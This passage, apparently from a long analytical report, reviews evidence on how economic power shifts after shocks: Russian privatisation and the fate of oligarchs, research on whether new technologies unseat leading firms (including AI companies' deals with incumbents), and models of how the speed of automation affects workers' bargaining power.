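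The other 164 tycoons were outsiders. They were on average ten years younger than the insiders, and almost half had made their first fortune in finance. Jews, whom the Soviet authorities had largely kept out of senior posts, made up 23 per cent of the outsiders and 2 per cent of the insiders.

Many more entrepreneurs count as insiders under a looser definition. The sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya found that up to 61 per cent of new entrepreneurs had worked for the Soviet state, and that more than half of the rest came from *nomenklatura* families. But the state had employed nearly everyone, so having worked for it is weak evidence of former power. Braguinsky's narrower definition is more informative, although it misses people whose parents helped them quietly.

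By the end of 2006, 158 of the 296 had lost their positions. Of these, 28 had died, retired or left for reasons that were not clearly involuntary. The government, rivals or their own partners had forced out the other 130, and Braguinsky calls this expropriation. In 45 cases, the expropriation came with violence or punishment, such as arrest, exile or an assassination attempt.

Braguinsky estimated each group's risk of expropriation under Yeltsin and under Vladimir Putin, who succeeded him at the turn of 2000.

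| Group | Yeltsin, 1995–99 | Putin, 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 37% | 35% |
| Outsiders | 17% | 33% |
| Active supporters of Yeltsin's 1996 campaign | 27% | 44% |
| Others | 26% | 30% |

Under Yeltsin, well-connected outsiders were taking over companies from red directors. After Putin became president, outsiders lost this advantage, and having helped Yeltsin became a liability. The second period is two years longer than the first, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than comparisons across time. About a fifth of those expropriated under Yeltsin were also punished, compared with more than half under Putin, including every Jewish tycoon who lost his business in those years.

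### The political elite

The people who ran ministries and regions changed less than the owners of banks did. *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* (Snegovaya, 2023) brings together several surveys, including one by Iván Szelényi and Szonja Szelényi on whether old elites in post-communist countries had kept their places. In 1993, former Communist Party members made up 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's political elite, compared with 47 per cent in Lithuania, 44 per cent in Estonia and 30 per cent in Poland. Eric Hanley and two co-authors found that most people running Russian state firms in 1993 had also run them before 1991. Almost two thirds of the private business elite had belonged to the party.

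Party membership is a crude measure, because the Soviet party had about 19 million members in the late 1980s and most of them had no power. Kryshtanovskaya counted only people from the *nomenklatura* and still found they made up 78 per cent of regional elites in 1992 and 66 per cent a decade later.

*New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999) compared the 135 people at the very top in 1988 with the 98 there in 1996 and found that hardly anyone had moved directly from one group to the other. Many of the old leaders had taken lesser posts, and most of the new ones had already been fairly senior. Semenova (2012), in *Continuities in the Formation of Russian Political Elites*, likewise found that people from the lower ranks of the *nomenklatura* had moved up. Snegovaya, citing work by Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White, calls this a "revolution of the second secretaries", in which deputies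 who had waited years for their elderly superiors to die took over their jobs.

Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) found in *Long Soviet shadows* that about 60 per cent of their sample of leading figures in Putin's regime had begun a *nomenklatura* career before 1991 or had parents in the *nomenklatura*. *They are from the Soviet Union*, an account of the study in The Insider, gives about the same share for 2010 and 2020. Military and security officers, who attract more attention, made up 30 to 37 per cent of the sample, and most were not from the *nomenklatura*.

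The meaning of the 60 per cent is less clear. Most of these people had links to the middle and lower ranks, and The Moscow Times (2025) objects that children of factory directors are hardly a hereditary aristocracy. Ambitious people born in the 1950s also had few careers open to them outside the Soviet state. Lane (1997) argued in *Transition under Eltsin* that *nomenklatura* origins are a poor guide to whether an elite has changed, because members of the *nomenklatura* differed in their interests and outlooks. Under this measure, a junior official of 1990 who became a minister in 2010 counts as continuity, despite having gained a great deal of power. Still, a group of at most 3 per cent of the population would be very unlikely to supply close to 60 per cent of the country's leaders by chance.

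### How the state recovered control

In 1996 Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6 per cent of GDP. Even so, they looked powerful compared with a state that could not pay its soldiers on time. In the early 2000s, economic growth and rising oil prices refilled the treasury.

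Putin moved first against the oligarchs who owned television channels. Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, and he soon left the country. Gazprom took over his network the next year. Berezovsky also went into exile. At Gazprom, the red director Rem Vyakhirev had arranged that nobcould remove him without the unanimous consent of the board, on which he sat. The government still replaced him in 2001. In October 2003 police arrested Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in Russia, who was funding opposition parties. The tax authorities sent his company, Yukos, enormous bills, and the state oil company Rosneft ended up with its main oil fields.

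Few Russians objected. In a poll in July 2003, 88 per cent of respondents said that all large fortunes were illegal in origin, and 77 per cent wanted to revise the results of privatisation at least in part. Many oligarchs had also concealed their income, which made them easy to prosecute. Braguinsky put the risk of expropriation under Putin at 53 per cent for those who had reported the least income and 24 per cent for those who had reported the most. But those who reported the least may have hidden money because they already felt unsafe, so reporting more may not have protected the others.

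The oligarchs did have some power. In the same years, carmakers' lobbying won import barriers worth $2,000 to $4,000 on each Russian car, when such cars cost $4,000 to $8,000. The oligarchs could use their wealth to win favourable policies as long as the Kremlin did not much mind. But they could not use it to protect what they owned, because they had no party, army or independent court behind them and their ownership depended on the goodwill of whoever was president. They lost their influence over the government just as it was growing stronger, whereas rich families in the American South had regained control of local government after the Civil War and could use it to defend their property.

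Insecurity has since spread to most of the business elite. *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026), a report by the Polish research centre OSW, describes growing competition for sources of income in which only the strongest players are relatively safe. It also finds that Putin's relatives and the families of his confidants are taking important positions, which gives them a personal interest in the regime surviving his death. According to OSW, the Kremlin has promoted veterans of the war in Ukraine as a "new elite" since 2024, but they do not yet have real power or large incomes.

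### Turnover, concentration and speed

Turnover was high in business and moderate in politics. More than half of the leading tycoons were newcomers, and more than half of all tycoons lost their positions within twelve years. In government, the people at the very top changed, but most of their successors came from lower in the same hierarchy.

Whether concentration rose depends on the comparison. The party-state controlled nearly all industry in 1990, and several hundred owners did in 2003, so control over firms became less concentrated. But private wealth was far more concentrated than it would have been if citizens had received equal shares and kept them. After 2003, much of the control returned to the state, and therefore to a small circle around the president.

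The speed of privatisation helped directors, who already ran the factories, and traders, who already had cash. A citizen with one voucher had neither control of a firm nor cash, and no time to acquire them. A slower sale would have given more people a chance to save, borrow or learn what the firms were worth, but it might not have removed the managers. Borocz and Rona-Tas expected most managers to keep their positions in Hungary and Poland too, where governments took longer to sell large firms. They reasoned that buyers with enough capital were scarce in all three countries.

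## Industry studies: when new technology unseats leading firms

Russia's new owners took over existing factories, but new technology can unseat owners even when they keep all their property. Management researchers have studied how often this happens in industries from cement to computers, where they can track which firms entered, left and led the market.

### Skill-destroying and skill-building change

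In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided technological discontinuities into two kinds, and many later studies use their distinction. A technological discontinuity is an advance so large that no improvement in the old technology can make it competitive. A competence-destroying discontinuity requires skills that existing firms lack. Quartz watches, for example, required knowledge of electronics, which makers of mechanical watches had never needed. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on existing skills. When jets replaced propeller aircraft, airlines still knew how to plan routes and sell tickets.

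Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers over a combined 165 years and identified eight technological discontinuities. New firms introduced the ones that destroyed existing skills, while established firms introduced the ones that built on them. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of the study, the data also supported their predictions about entry and exit. Many firms leave the industry after either kind of change, but many also enter after a skill-destroying one, while few enter after a skill-building one, so fewer, established firms share the market. The airlines never faced a skill-destroying change, so the evidence on such changes comes only from cement and minicomputers.

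American tyre-making shows that technology can concentrate an industry without unseating its leaders. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the wave of closures in the 1920s mainly to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine dating from 1916. Firms that failed to adopt the new methods went out of business. Goodyear, Firestone and Goodrich, already among the largest producers, stayed at the top.

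In a follow-up on cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that after a technological discontinuity, rival designs usually compete until one becomes the standard. How long this takes depends on whether the discontinuity built on existing skills or made them obsolete. Researchers who sort shocks by speed will therefore also partly sort them by type, and may mistake the effect of type for the effect of speed.

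### Disruption from below

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes a threat that can take many years to develop. A disruptive technology is at first worse than the established one by most customers' standards. It sells only to a niche of customers who value something else about it, such as its small size or low price. Its makers keep improving it until it is good enough for the main market, and by then they are well ahead of the established firms.

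Suppose mainstream customers need a performance of 100, rising by 10 per cent a year, and the new technology starts at 20. It will meet their needs in just under seven years if it improves by 40 per cent a year (ln 5 / ln(1.4/1.1) ≈ 6.7), but in more than eighteen if it improves by 20 per cent. The popular claim implies that established firms should cope much better with the slower improvement. In Christensen's account, the extra years help them little, because for most of that time their best customers do not want the product and the niche is too small to justify much investment. Konno (2026), in *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory*, credits the theory with explaining how well-run firms can lose market share through decisions that are rational at the time.

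Christensen's theory also differs from Tushman and Anderson's in expecting established firms to master even a skill-destroying technology if their existing customers wanted it. The Open University uses the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, which led the minicomputer market in the 1960s and 1970s but missed the personal computer. Its engineers could have built one, but the company was organised to make high profits on expensive machines. Christensen came to think that the term "disruptive technology" was misleading.

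Critics doubt how widely the theory applies. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), Danneels objected that Christensen gave no clear criteria for recognising a disruptive technology in advance. Amazon served mainstream book buyers from the start, and DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes. Christensen had also studied only technologies that succeeded, leaving out failures such as the Iridium satellite phone. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, and only seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements.

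Researchers dispute even Christensen's central case, the computer disk drive. Drives shrank from 14 inches to 8, then to 5.25 and 3.5. David McKendrick and two co-authors concluded that entrants clearly beat incumbents only in the move to 5.25 inches. Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drives were more likely to enter new segments and less likely to leave the industry. But an experienced firm can survive and still lose first place, and Danneels points out that these studies of entry and survival did not test Christensen's claim about market leadership.

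Henry Chesbrough's comparison of countries is more useful for judging speed. American disk-drive makers lost their lead to start-ups as the technology changed, while Japanese incumbents kept theirs. Both groups faced the same sequence of technologies at about the same time, so the pace of change cannot explain the difference. In the United States, experienced engineers moved between firms more easily, and start-ups could raise venture capital. Japanese suppliers and customers had closer ties, which made it harder for newcomers to win business.

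### How often leading firms survive

Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis studied radical innovations in office products and consumer durables over 150 years. They counted a firm as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of the product. After the Second World War, incumbents introduced 75 per cent of these innovations. This is good evidence against the idea that established firms rarely innovate, but a firm can introduce a product and then lose the market to another firm.

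Many entrants are incumbents in another industry. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that nearly all the dominant American makers of television sets had previously been dominant makers of radios. Canon and Nikon used their experience with optics to enter the market for machines that print circuits on silicon chips. Researchers who looked only at the new industry would count these firms as newcomers, although they were already large and established. Counting turnover industry by industry therefore overstates how much power moves to people who had none.

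The results also depend on when a study stops tracking firms. In 2004 Danneels cited Kodak as an incumbent that had embraced digital imaging early and, along with Fuji, dominated the digital camera industry, but Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012.

In 2013, Anna Bergek and three co-authors made the most general case for incumbents, after studying gas turbines and cars. They argued that other researchers overestimate entrants and underestimate how well established firms can combine new technologies with old skills. In both industries the fiercest competition was among incumbents, some of which did badly. The car industry is now a weaker example, because Tesla and several Chinese entrants have since sold electric cars in very large numbers.

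### What a firm needs besides the technology

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner but lost the market to General Electric, which hospitals already trusted for its quality and service. Teece called advantages like these complementary assets. They are generic if anyone can buy them, like ordinary factory equipment, and specialised if they suit a particular use and take years to build.

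Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, applied the idea to four American industries between 1972 and 1997. In each, a new technology made the technical skills of established firms much less valuable. In two of the industries, entrants needed only generic assets to sell the new technology. Makers of personal computers assembled standard parts and sold the machines through shops. Mini-mills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces, sold their steel through independent dealers.

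In pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, entrants needed help from the incumbents. A new drug could take 15 years and more than $500 million to reach the market, and established drug companies had large sales forces and experience with regulators. The start-up Genentech developed the first genetically engineered drug, a form of human insulin, but the established firm Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it. Mobile phone companies depended on the existing telephone network to connect most of their calls.

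Rothaermel and Hill looked for the year when the trend in incumbents' returns changed, after adjusting for economic growth and industry concentration. Returns worsened in steel from 1981 and in computers from 1983. They improved in pharmaceuticals from 1985 or 1986 and in telecommunications from 1985 or 1988, depending on the measure. After the change, drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year and telecommunications companies formed 53, compared with five in computers and six in steel.

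The same four industries provide a rough test of whether speed matters. Mini-mills took thirty years to grow from almost nothing to half of American steel sales, and many of the older steelmakers went bankrupt. Mobile phones spread much faster, from 91,000 American subscribers in 1984 to about 33 million in 1995, yet the established telephone companies became more profitable. In computers, returns began to fall only two years after IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. Genetic engineering dates from 1973, and its first drug went on sale nine years later.

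| | Incumbents' returns fell | Incumbents' returns rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster change** | Computers | Telecommunications |
| **Slower change** | Steel | Pharmaceuticals |

Speed therefore does not predict which incumbents gained, while complementary assets fit all four cases. But four cases are very few, and other events may explain some of the results. The government broke up the Bell telephone monopoly in 1984, and American steelmakers faced a deep recession and foreign competition in the early 1980s. Rothaermel and Hill also already knew how each industry had fared when they decided which assets were specialised.

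These assets also affect what helps an individual incumbent. Where they were specialised, incumbents that spent more on research did better, probably because they could judge which start-ups to work with. Where they were generic, entrants had little reason to form alliances, but incumbents with plenty of cash could buy the entrants instead. In those industries, incumbents with more cash had higher returns on shareholders' equity, but the result for returns on total assets was unclear.

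### First movers and the pace of change

Research on first movers, the firms that open a new market, deals with speed more directly. It applies to incumbents because a first mover that keeps its lead becomes one. In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that the lead is most likely to last where the technology improves slowly and customers adopt the product slowly. Disruptor League's *Why Being First is not Always an Advantage* (2017) gives Hoover in vacuum cleaners and Coca-Cola in soft drinks as examples. Where technology and adoption both move quickly, the first mover struggles to supply the fast-growing market, and rivals can overtake it with better products.

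The argument is plausible, but such examples are weak evidence for it. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out that many celebrated first movers were not first. Coca-Cola went on sale in 1886, a year after Dr Pepper. If people remember the winning firm as the one that started the market, first movers will seem to have done better than they did. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) adds that competitors now seem to imitate or replace new products sooner than they used to, which would shorten any lead.

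Suarez and Lanzolla also use pace in a different sense, to mean how much a product improves each year. A product that improves by 7 per cent a year doubles its performance in ten years, while one that improves by 26 per cent a year becomes ten times better. A first mover in the faster market must therefore survive much more total change. The theory somewhat supports the view that leaders fall more often in fast-moving industries, but it does not compare the same amount of change at two speeds.

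### Why some replacements take decades

How fast one technology replaces another depends on more than the new technology's quality. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, distinguish how well a product was built to perform from how well it performs in use. An excellent electric car is of limited use to a driver who has nowhere to charge it. The old technology may also keep improving. Petrol cars gained better engines and cleaner fuels while electric cars still lacked chargers.

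Suppose a new product has a potential performance of 100 and the old one performs at 60. If everything the new product depends on is ready, it is better from the first day. If missing infrastructure holds it to 40 at first, and its performance then rises by 5 a year, the time it takes to catch up depends on how fast the old product improves.

| | Old product stays at 60 | Old product improves by 3 a year |
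|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure ready** | New product ahead at once | Ahead at once, but its lead shrinks |
| **Infrastructure missing** | Level after 4 years | Level after 10 years |

Adner and Kapoor likewise expected replacement to be fastest where the new technology faces few obstacles and the old one has little room to improve, and slowest where both conditions are reversed. They tested this on ten generations of the machines that print circuits on chips, introduced between 1972 and 2009. They measured the time from each generation's first commercial sale until it dominated the market. Some generations took over quickly, others slowly, and some never did. The theory explained these differences well, although ten cases in one industry are few for testing a theory with four categories.

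Buyers of these machines were well informed and eager for better performance, so their ignorance or reluctance does not explain the delays. The industry is therefore useful for studying technical obstacles, but it is a poor guide to markets where customers are slow to change their habits.

Slow replacement is often a sign that the incumbent technology is strong. If the old product still has room to improve, that may both slow its replacement and help its makers survive. The extra time may not be what saved them, as with the lobbying that held back China's railways.

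Slow replacement also does not guarantee that leading firms survive. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that established makers of chip-printing machines repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation arrived, even though they had invested in it. The new machines combined familiar components in different ways, but the established makers' engineers kept relying on lessons from the old designs. A modest technical change can therefore unseat a leading firm if it makes the engineers' understanding of the product outdated.

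### The computer revolution in share prices

Market shares show a shift in power only once customers have moved. Share prices can reveal it earlier because they depend on the profits investors expect. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) used share prices to date the shift from old firms to new ones during the computer revolution.

The total value of American shares was greater than a year's GDP in 1972. According to an early version of the study, *The information technology revolution and the stock market*, it had fallen to 0.45 times GDP by 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade. It then rose steadily to more than twice GDP by about 2000. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that investors realised by 1973 that computers would transform business and that the firms then on the stock market were not ready to use them. The firms that would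 use them were not yet on the market, and many did not yet exist, so the value of existing firms could fall long before investors were able to buy shares in the new ones.

New firms brought in the technology only after the mid-1980s. One reason for the delay, in this account, was that takeovers did not reliably remove bad managers. An investor can in principle buy a badly run company and replace its managers, but many inefficient firms escaped takeover until the mid-1980s. Their managers could therefore stay in charge of their companies for a decade after shareholders had lost much of their money.

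The oil shock and the recession are a serious rival explanation. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and the economy went into a deep recession. An earlier paper by Hobijn and Jovanovic considered oil prices, greater market volatility and bubbles, and argued that computers explain some facts that these do not. But the fall was very large for a threat so far in the future. If investors discount future profits at 5 per cent, a company that earns $10 million a year is worth $200 million if the profits last forever. If the profits will stop completely after twelve years, it is worth $89 million, or 56 per cent less. For computers alone to explain a fall of this size, investors would have had to expect the typical listed company to lose all its profits by the mid-1980s. Computers may well have contributed, but the oil shock and the recession probably explain much of the fall in 1973 and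 1974.

If Hobijn and Jovanovic are even partly right, whether a technological shock is fast or slow depends on whose power one measures. Shareholders lost money within two years, managers stayed in charge for another ten, and the new firms took about two decades to become dominant.

### Entrants and incumbents in AI

Established technology companies did much of the research behind modern AI. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But two entrants, OpenAI and later Anthropic, turned it into some of the most successful products. Google had the technical skills before it had the product, as Digital Equipment Corporation did, but unlike that company it caught up. Its Gemini models now compete with those of both entrants.

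The entrants also needed enormous computing power, which the incumbents owned. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft held a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic and rented it computing power. The next month, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These deals resemble the alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms, in which the incumbents shared in the entrants' success.

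The resemblance is imperfect, because computing power is not a fully specialised asset. Anthropic can rent it from several competing suppliers, which limits each one's power. Both entrants also sell directly to the public over the internet, whereas Genentech needed Eli Lilly's sales force. Rothaermel and Hill's theory implies that the entrants will need the incumbents much less if computing power becomes plentiful.

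So far the incumbents have gained at least as much as the entrants. Despite the remarkable rise of new firms, there has been little turnover among the largest technology companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In the same month Nvidia, which already led the market for graphics chips before the AI boom, became the first company worth $5 trillion, up from less than $400 billion at the end of 2022. That gain was more than nine times OpenAI's entire value. OpenAI and Anthropic have annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

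Older software and information companies are more exposed. In early February 2026, shares in many of them fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells a leading legal database, lost about 16 per cent of its value in a day. As in the 1970s, investors expected a loss of profits that had mostly not happened yet. Their fears may be excessive, because these companies have specialised assets such as proprietary records and long-standing relationships with clients.

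Whether AI has increased concentration depends on the market. Chatbots gave Google's search engine its first serious competition in years, so power in search may have become less concentrated. But the stock market became more concentrated. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew from about a quarter of its value at the end of 2022 to about 40 per cent at the end of 2025. Enthusiasm for AI was probably the main reason, though several of these companies also had other profitable businesses.

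Control over the companies is even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, because their shares carry extra votes. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that divides control between two small groups, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have their own company, which holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. A new company can therefore take business from older ones and make many outside investors richer while a handful of people still make its decisions.

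## Labour-market studies: how speed affects workers' bargaining power

The richest tenth of American households own almost all of the country's company shares (Beraja and Zorzi, *Inefficient Automation*, 2024). Most other people's economic power depends mainly on what they can demand from an employer, which in turn depends on what each side could do without the other. Suppose a worker produces $1,000 a week, and the employer and worker equally split the gains from working together. The wage will be $900 if the worker could earn $800 elsewhere, but $650 if the only alternative is $300 in benefits, even though the worker produces the same amount in both cases.

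A technological shock worsens workers' alternatives when it puts many people with the same skills out of work at once. Colleges have a limited number of training places, savings run out after some months, and firms create new kinds of jobs only gradually. If people lose their jobs faster than they can retrain or find new work, those who are still employed also have less bargaining power, because their employer can replace them with someone who is unemployed.

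Workers' bargaining power also depends on employers' alternatives to them. Research co-authored by Acemoglu and described by MIT News found that American firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned more than others with similar qualifications. The researchers attribute 52 per cent of the growth in income inequality between 1980 and 2016 to automation, including about 10 percentage points from this targeting. The targeting also cancelled out 60 to 90 per cent of automation's potential productivity gains, so these firms were often cutting pay more than improving production.

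### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati's model of displaced workers, which varies only the speed of automation, comes nearest to the ideal test. Routine jobs employ 35 per cent of the working-age population at the start, and AI eventually takes over all of them. Three equations track what happens to the people who held them:

dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + µ)U

dN/dt = ρU

dD/dt = µU

U is the share of the population that is out of work and retraining, N is the share in non-routine jobs, and D is the share that has left the labour force for good. Φ is the yearly flow of newly displaced workers, which rises and falls as adoption moves along the logistic curve. Each year people complete their retraining at the rate ρ, which is 0.2, and give up at the rate µ, where

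µ = 0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w

(or zero, if this is negative). Here q is the number of people joining the queue divided by the number finishing retraining, and w is the non-routine wage relative to its starting level. People therefore give up sooner when the queue is filling quickly and when non-routine jobs pay less. The wage falls as more retrained workers compete for those jobs. If N rises from 65 to 80 per cent, for example, the wage falls by about 13 per cent.

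| | Slow adoption (κ = 0.15) | Fast adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 per cent adoption | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement (% of population a year) | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Out of the labour force for good (% of population) | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Final share in non-routine jobs (% of population) | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Final non-routine wage (start = 100) | 79.6 | 84.6 |

About a fifth of displaced workers give up looking for work under slow adoption, and two fifths do under fast adoption. The share of the population that leaves the labour force for good rises steeply at low adoption speeds (κ) and then levels off, from about 3 per cent at a κ of 0.05 to 10.7 per cent at 0.36 and 15 per cent at 1.2.

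Fast adoption lowers wages more at first, because many retrained workers enter the job market at once. After about 33 years, wages are higher than under slow adoption, because fewer people have completed retraining. Wages alone would therefore give the misleading impression that speed had helped workers.

The speed effect depends on the assumption that people give up faster when the queue is congested or wages fall. If the rate of giving up, µ, were constant, the share of displaced workers who eventually gave up rather than retrained would be µ / (ρ + µ), where ρ is the retraining rate. With ρ at 0.2 and µ at 0.05, a fifth would drop out whether adoption took five years or fifty. The assumed response to wages fits research on American workers who faced Chinese competition, but Levy Yeyati leaves the response to congestion for later studies to estimate. Nobody has tested the model as a whole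 against data.

Two other assumptions bias the results in opposite directions. One is that nobody who leaves the labour force ever returns, which exaggerates the lasting harm from sudden job losses. The other is that a fifth of the queue completes retraining each year, however long the queue is, which understates the harm because colleges can't always add places. With a fixed number of places, speed would matter even if µ were constant. If a college can train ten people a year, nobody waits when ten lose their jobs each year, but when a hundred lose their jobs at once, the last ten wait nine years, and many will give up before then.

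Levy Yeyati also calculates a best speed, at which adoption takes about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with about 5 years at an illustrative market speed. This is weak evidence that markets move too fast, because the calibration sets the social cost of permanent exit to match a gap between the two speeds. The finding that better retraining raises the best speed is more useful. Rapid creation of new kinds of work also raises it, but the main version of the model leaves this out.

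### Why some transitions take a generation

Workers also adapt to some technologies much faster than to others. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census records of American men to compare manufacturing innovations after 1900, such as electricity and the assembly line, with information and communication technology (ICT) after 1980. It measures each occupation's exposure by how many of its workers were in the industries that used the new technology most.

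Employment in the exposed manufacturing occupations grew strongly between 1900 and 1920, while manufacturing wages rose little relative to other wages. In the ICT episode, wages in the exposed occupations rose quickly in the 1980s, but employment did not respond until after 2000, and its response over forty years was about half as large as in the earlier episode. Slow diffusion of computers would not explain this, because wages would then have risen slowly too.

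The two episodes differed mainly in how older workers responded. The employment response was 21 per cent larger among men under 30 than among older men in the manufacturing episode, and 124 per cent larger in the ICT episode, when older men hardly moved into the growing occupations. Adão and colleagues attribute this to how specific the new skills were. The occupations that gained from ICT used a mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks that was unusually different from the mix in other jobs. The mix in the manufacturing occupations of 1900 was much more similar to that in the rest of the economy, although Adão and colleagues had to judge this from modern task descriptions.

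People who already had the right skills for ICT could therefore earn high pay for about two decades, until a new generation had trained to compete with them. This made the transition slower and more unequal, and younger generations received more of the gains. The comparison covers only two episodes, and much else about American work changed between them, but it suggests that a technology can shift bargaining power between groups of workers for decades if few people can learn to use it, even when it does not spread unusually fast.

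### Automation against investment

Retraining helps only if there is well-paid work to retrain for, and that depends partly on investment. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a race between automation and capital accumulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) The mechanism resembles the capital shortage in Allen's account of the Engels' pause.

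In the model, production needs many different tasks, and machines can do a share Φ of them. If there are plenty of machines, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and people earn high wages for doing them. If there are too few, some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. Labour stays scarce only while

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

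where K is capital and L is labour. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per unit of labour. At 90 per cent it needs more than 9. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6, so without new investment wages would collapse once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks.

Suppose that machines take over a fixed share of the remaining human tasks each year and never run out of tasks to take over. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values then give these long-run growth rates:

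| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth (% a year) | Output growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 9% | 18 | 18 |
| 15% | 6 | 18 |
| 20% | 0, after a collapse | 18 |

The high growth rates follow from the assumption that capital is extremely productive, so only the pattern is worth taking seriously. Wages grow fastest at a moderate speed of automation. At 15 per cent a year workers still get richer, but their share of income shrinks towards zero because output grows three times as fast as wages. (The paper's formal proposition gives a labour share of one in this case, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates.)

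If machines can eventually do every task, the speed of automation only changes when wages collapse. They collapse shortly before full automation when the process takes twenty years, and after about three years when it takes five. Speed has more lasting effects, good or bad, when some tasks remain for workers. In one simulation, where a burst of automation is followed by slower progress, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

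A government could prevent the collapse in wages by holding automation back. In the twenty-year scenario, it would start to do so after about 14 years, and wages would keep growing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually almost all the output it could have had. The model also assumes that every household owns the same amount of capital, so people whose wages collapse lose their bargaining power as workers but still have an income from machines. Most real workers would lose their living as well.

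### The case for slowing down temporarily

Two studies of past automation support taxing it temporarily. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that American workers left disrupted routine jobs at a rate of 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, half would still be in those jobs after 26 years. The workers' incomes fell by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and recovered by 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have been a tax on automation technology of 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, falling to about 1 per cent by 2020.

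They found no gain from slower technological progress itself. Suppose a machine can do for $80 what a worker does for $100, and competition pushes the worker's wage down to $80. A 10 per cent tax on the machine keeps the wage at $88 and brings the government $8 for each job the machine does. If engineers had instead built a worse machine that cost $88 to run, the wage would also be $88, but the extra $8 would be used up in running the machine and the government would collect nothing.

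Lehr and Restrepo also applied the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years from 1990. They estimate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The rapid cut would have been justified only if workers had left the affected industries at a rate of 20 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent.

Beraja and Zorzi reach a similar conclusion by noting that people who have just lost a job can rarely borrow. A displaced worker may expect to earn well again in five years but needs money now. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so slowing automation would be efficient even if the government did not care about inequality. In their model, automation gets halfway to its full level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax on automation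 that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 and disappears after 25 years.

This policy makes workers in automated occupations better off by the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption. It makes other workers worse off by 0.19 per cent and new generations by 0.08 per cent, for an overall gain of 0.20 per cent. A 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4 per cent, so its size is very uncertain. Paying displaced workers directly would also work, but the payments would have to be about $20,000 each to help them as much.

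Both studies draw on the automation of routine work since the 1980s, which took decades. They also measure workers' consumption, which is only loosely related to their power. A worker who lives on a government transfer may consume as much as before but, without a job, can't bargain by threatening to stop work.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI is spreading faster than most of the technologies in these studies. Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026) collects figures from speeches by officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governor Michael Barr said the share of large firms using AI rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said use among workers rose from 30 to 45 per cent in about six months.

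On a logistic curve, a rise from 33 to 79 per cent in two years means a κ of about 1, the same as in Levy Yeyati's fast case. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI only to draft emails, so jobs are changing much more slowly than this figure implies.

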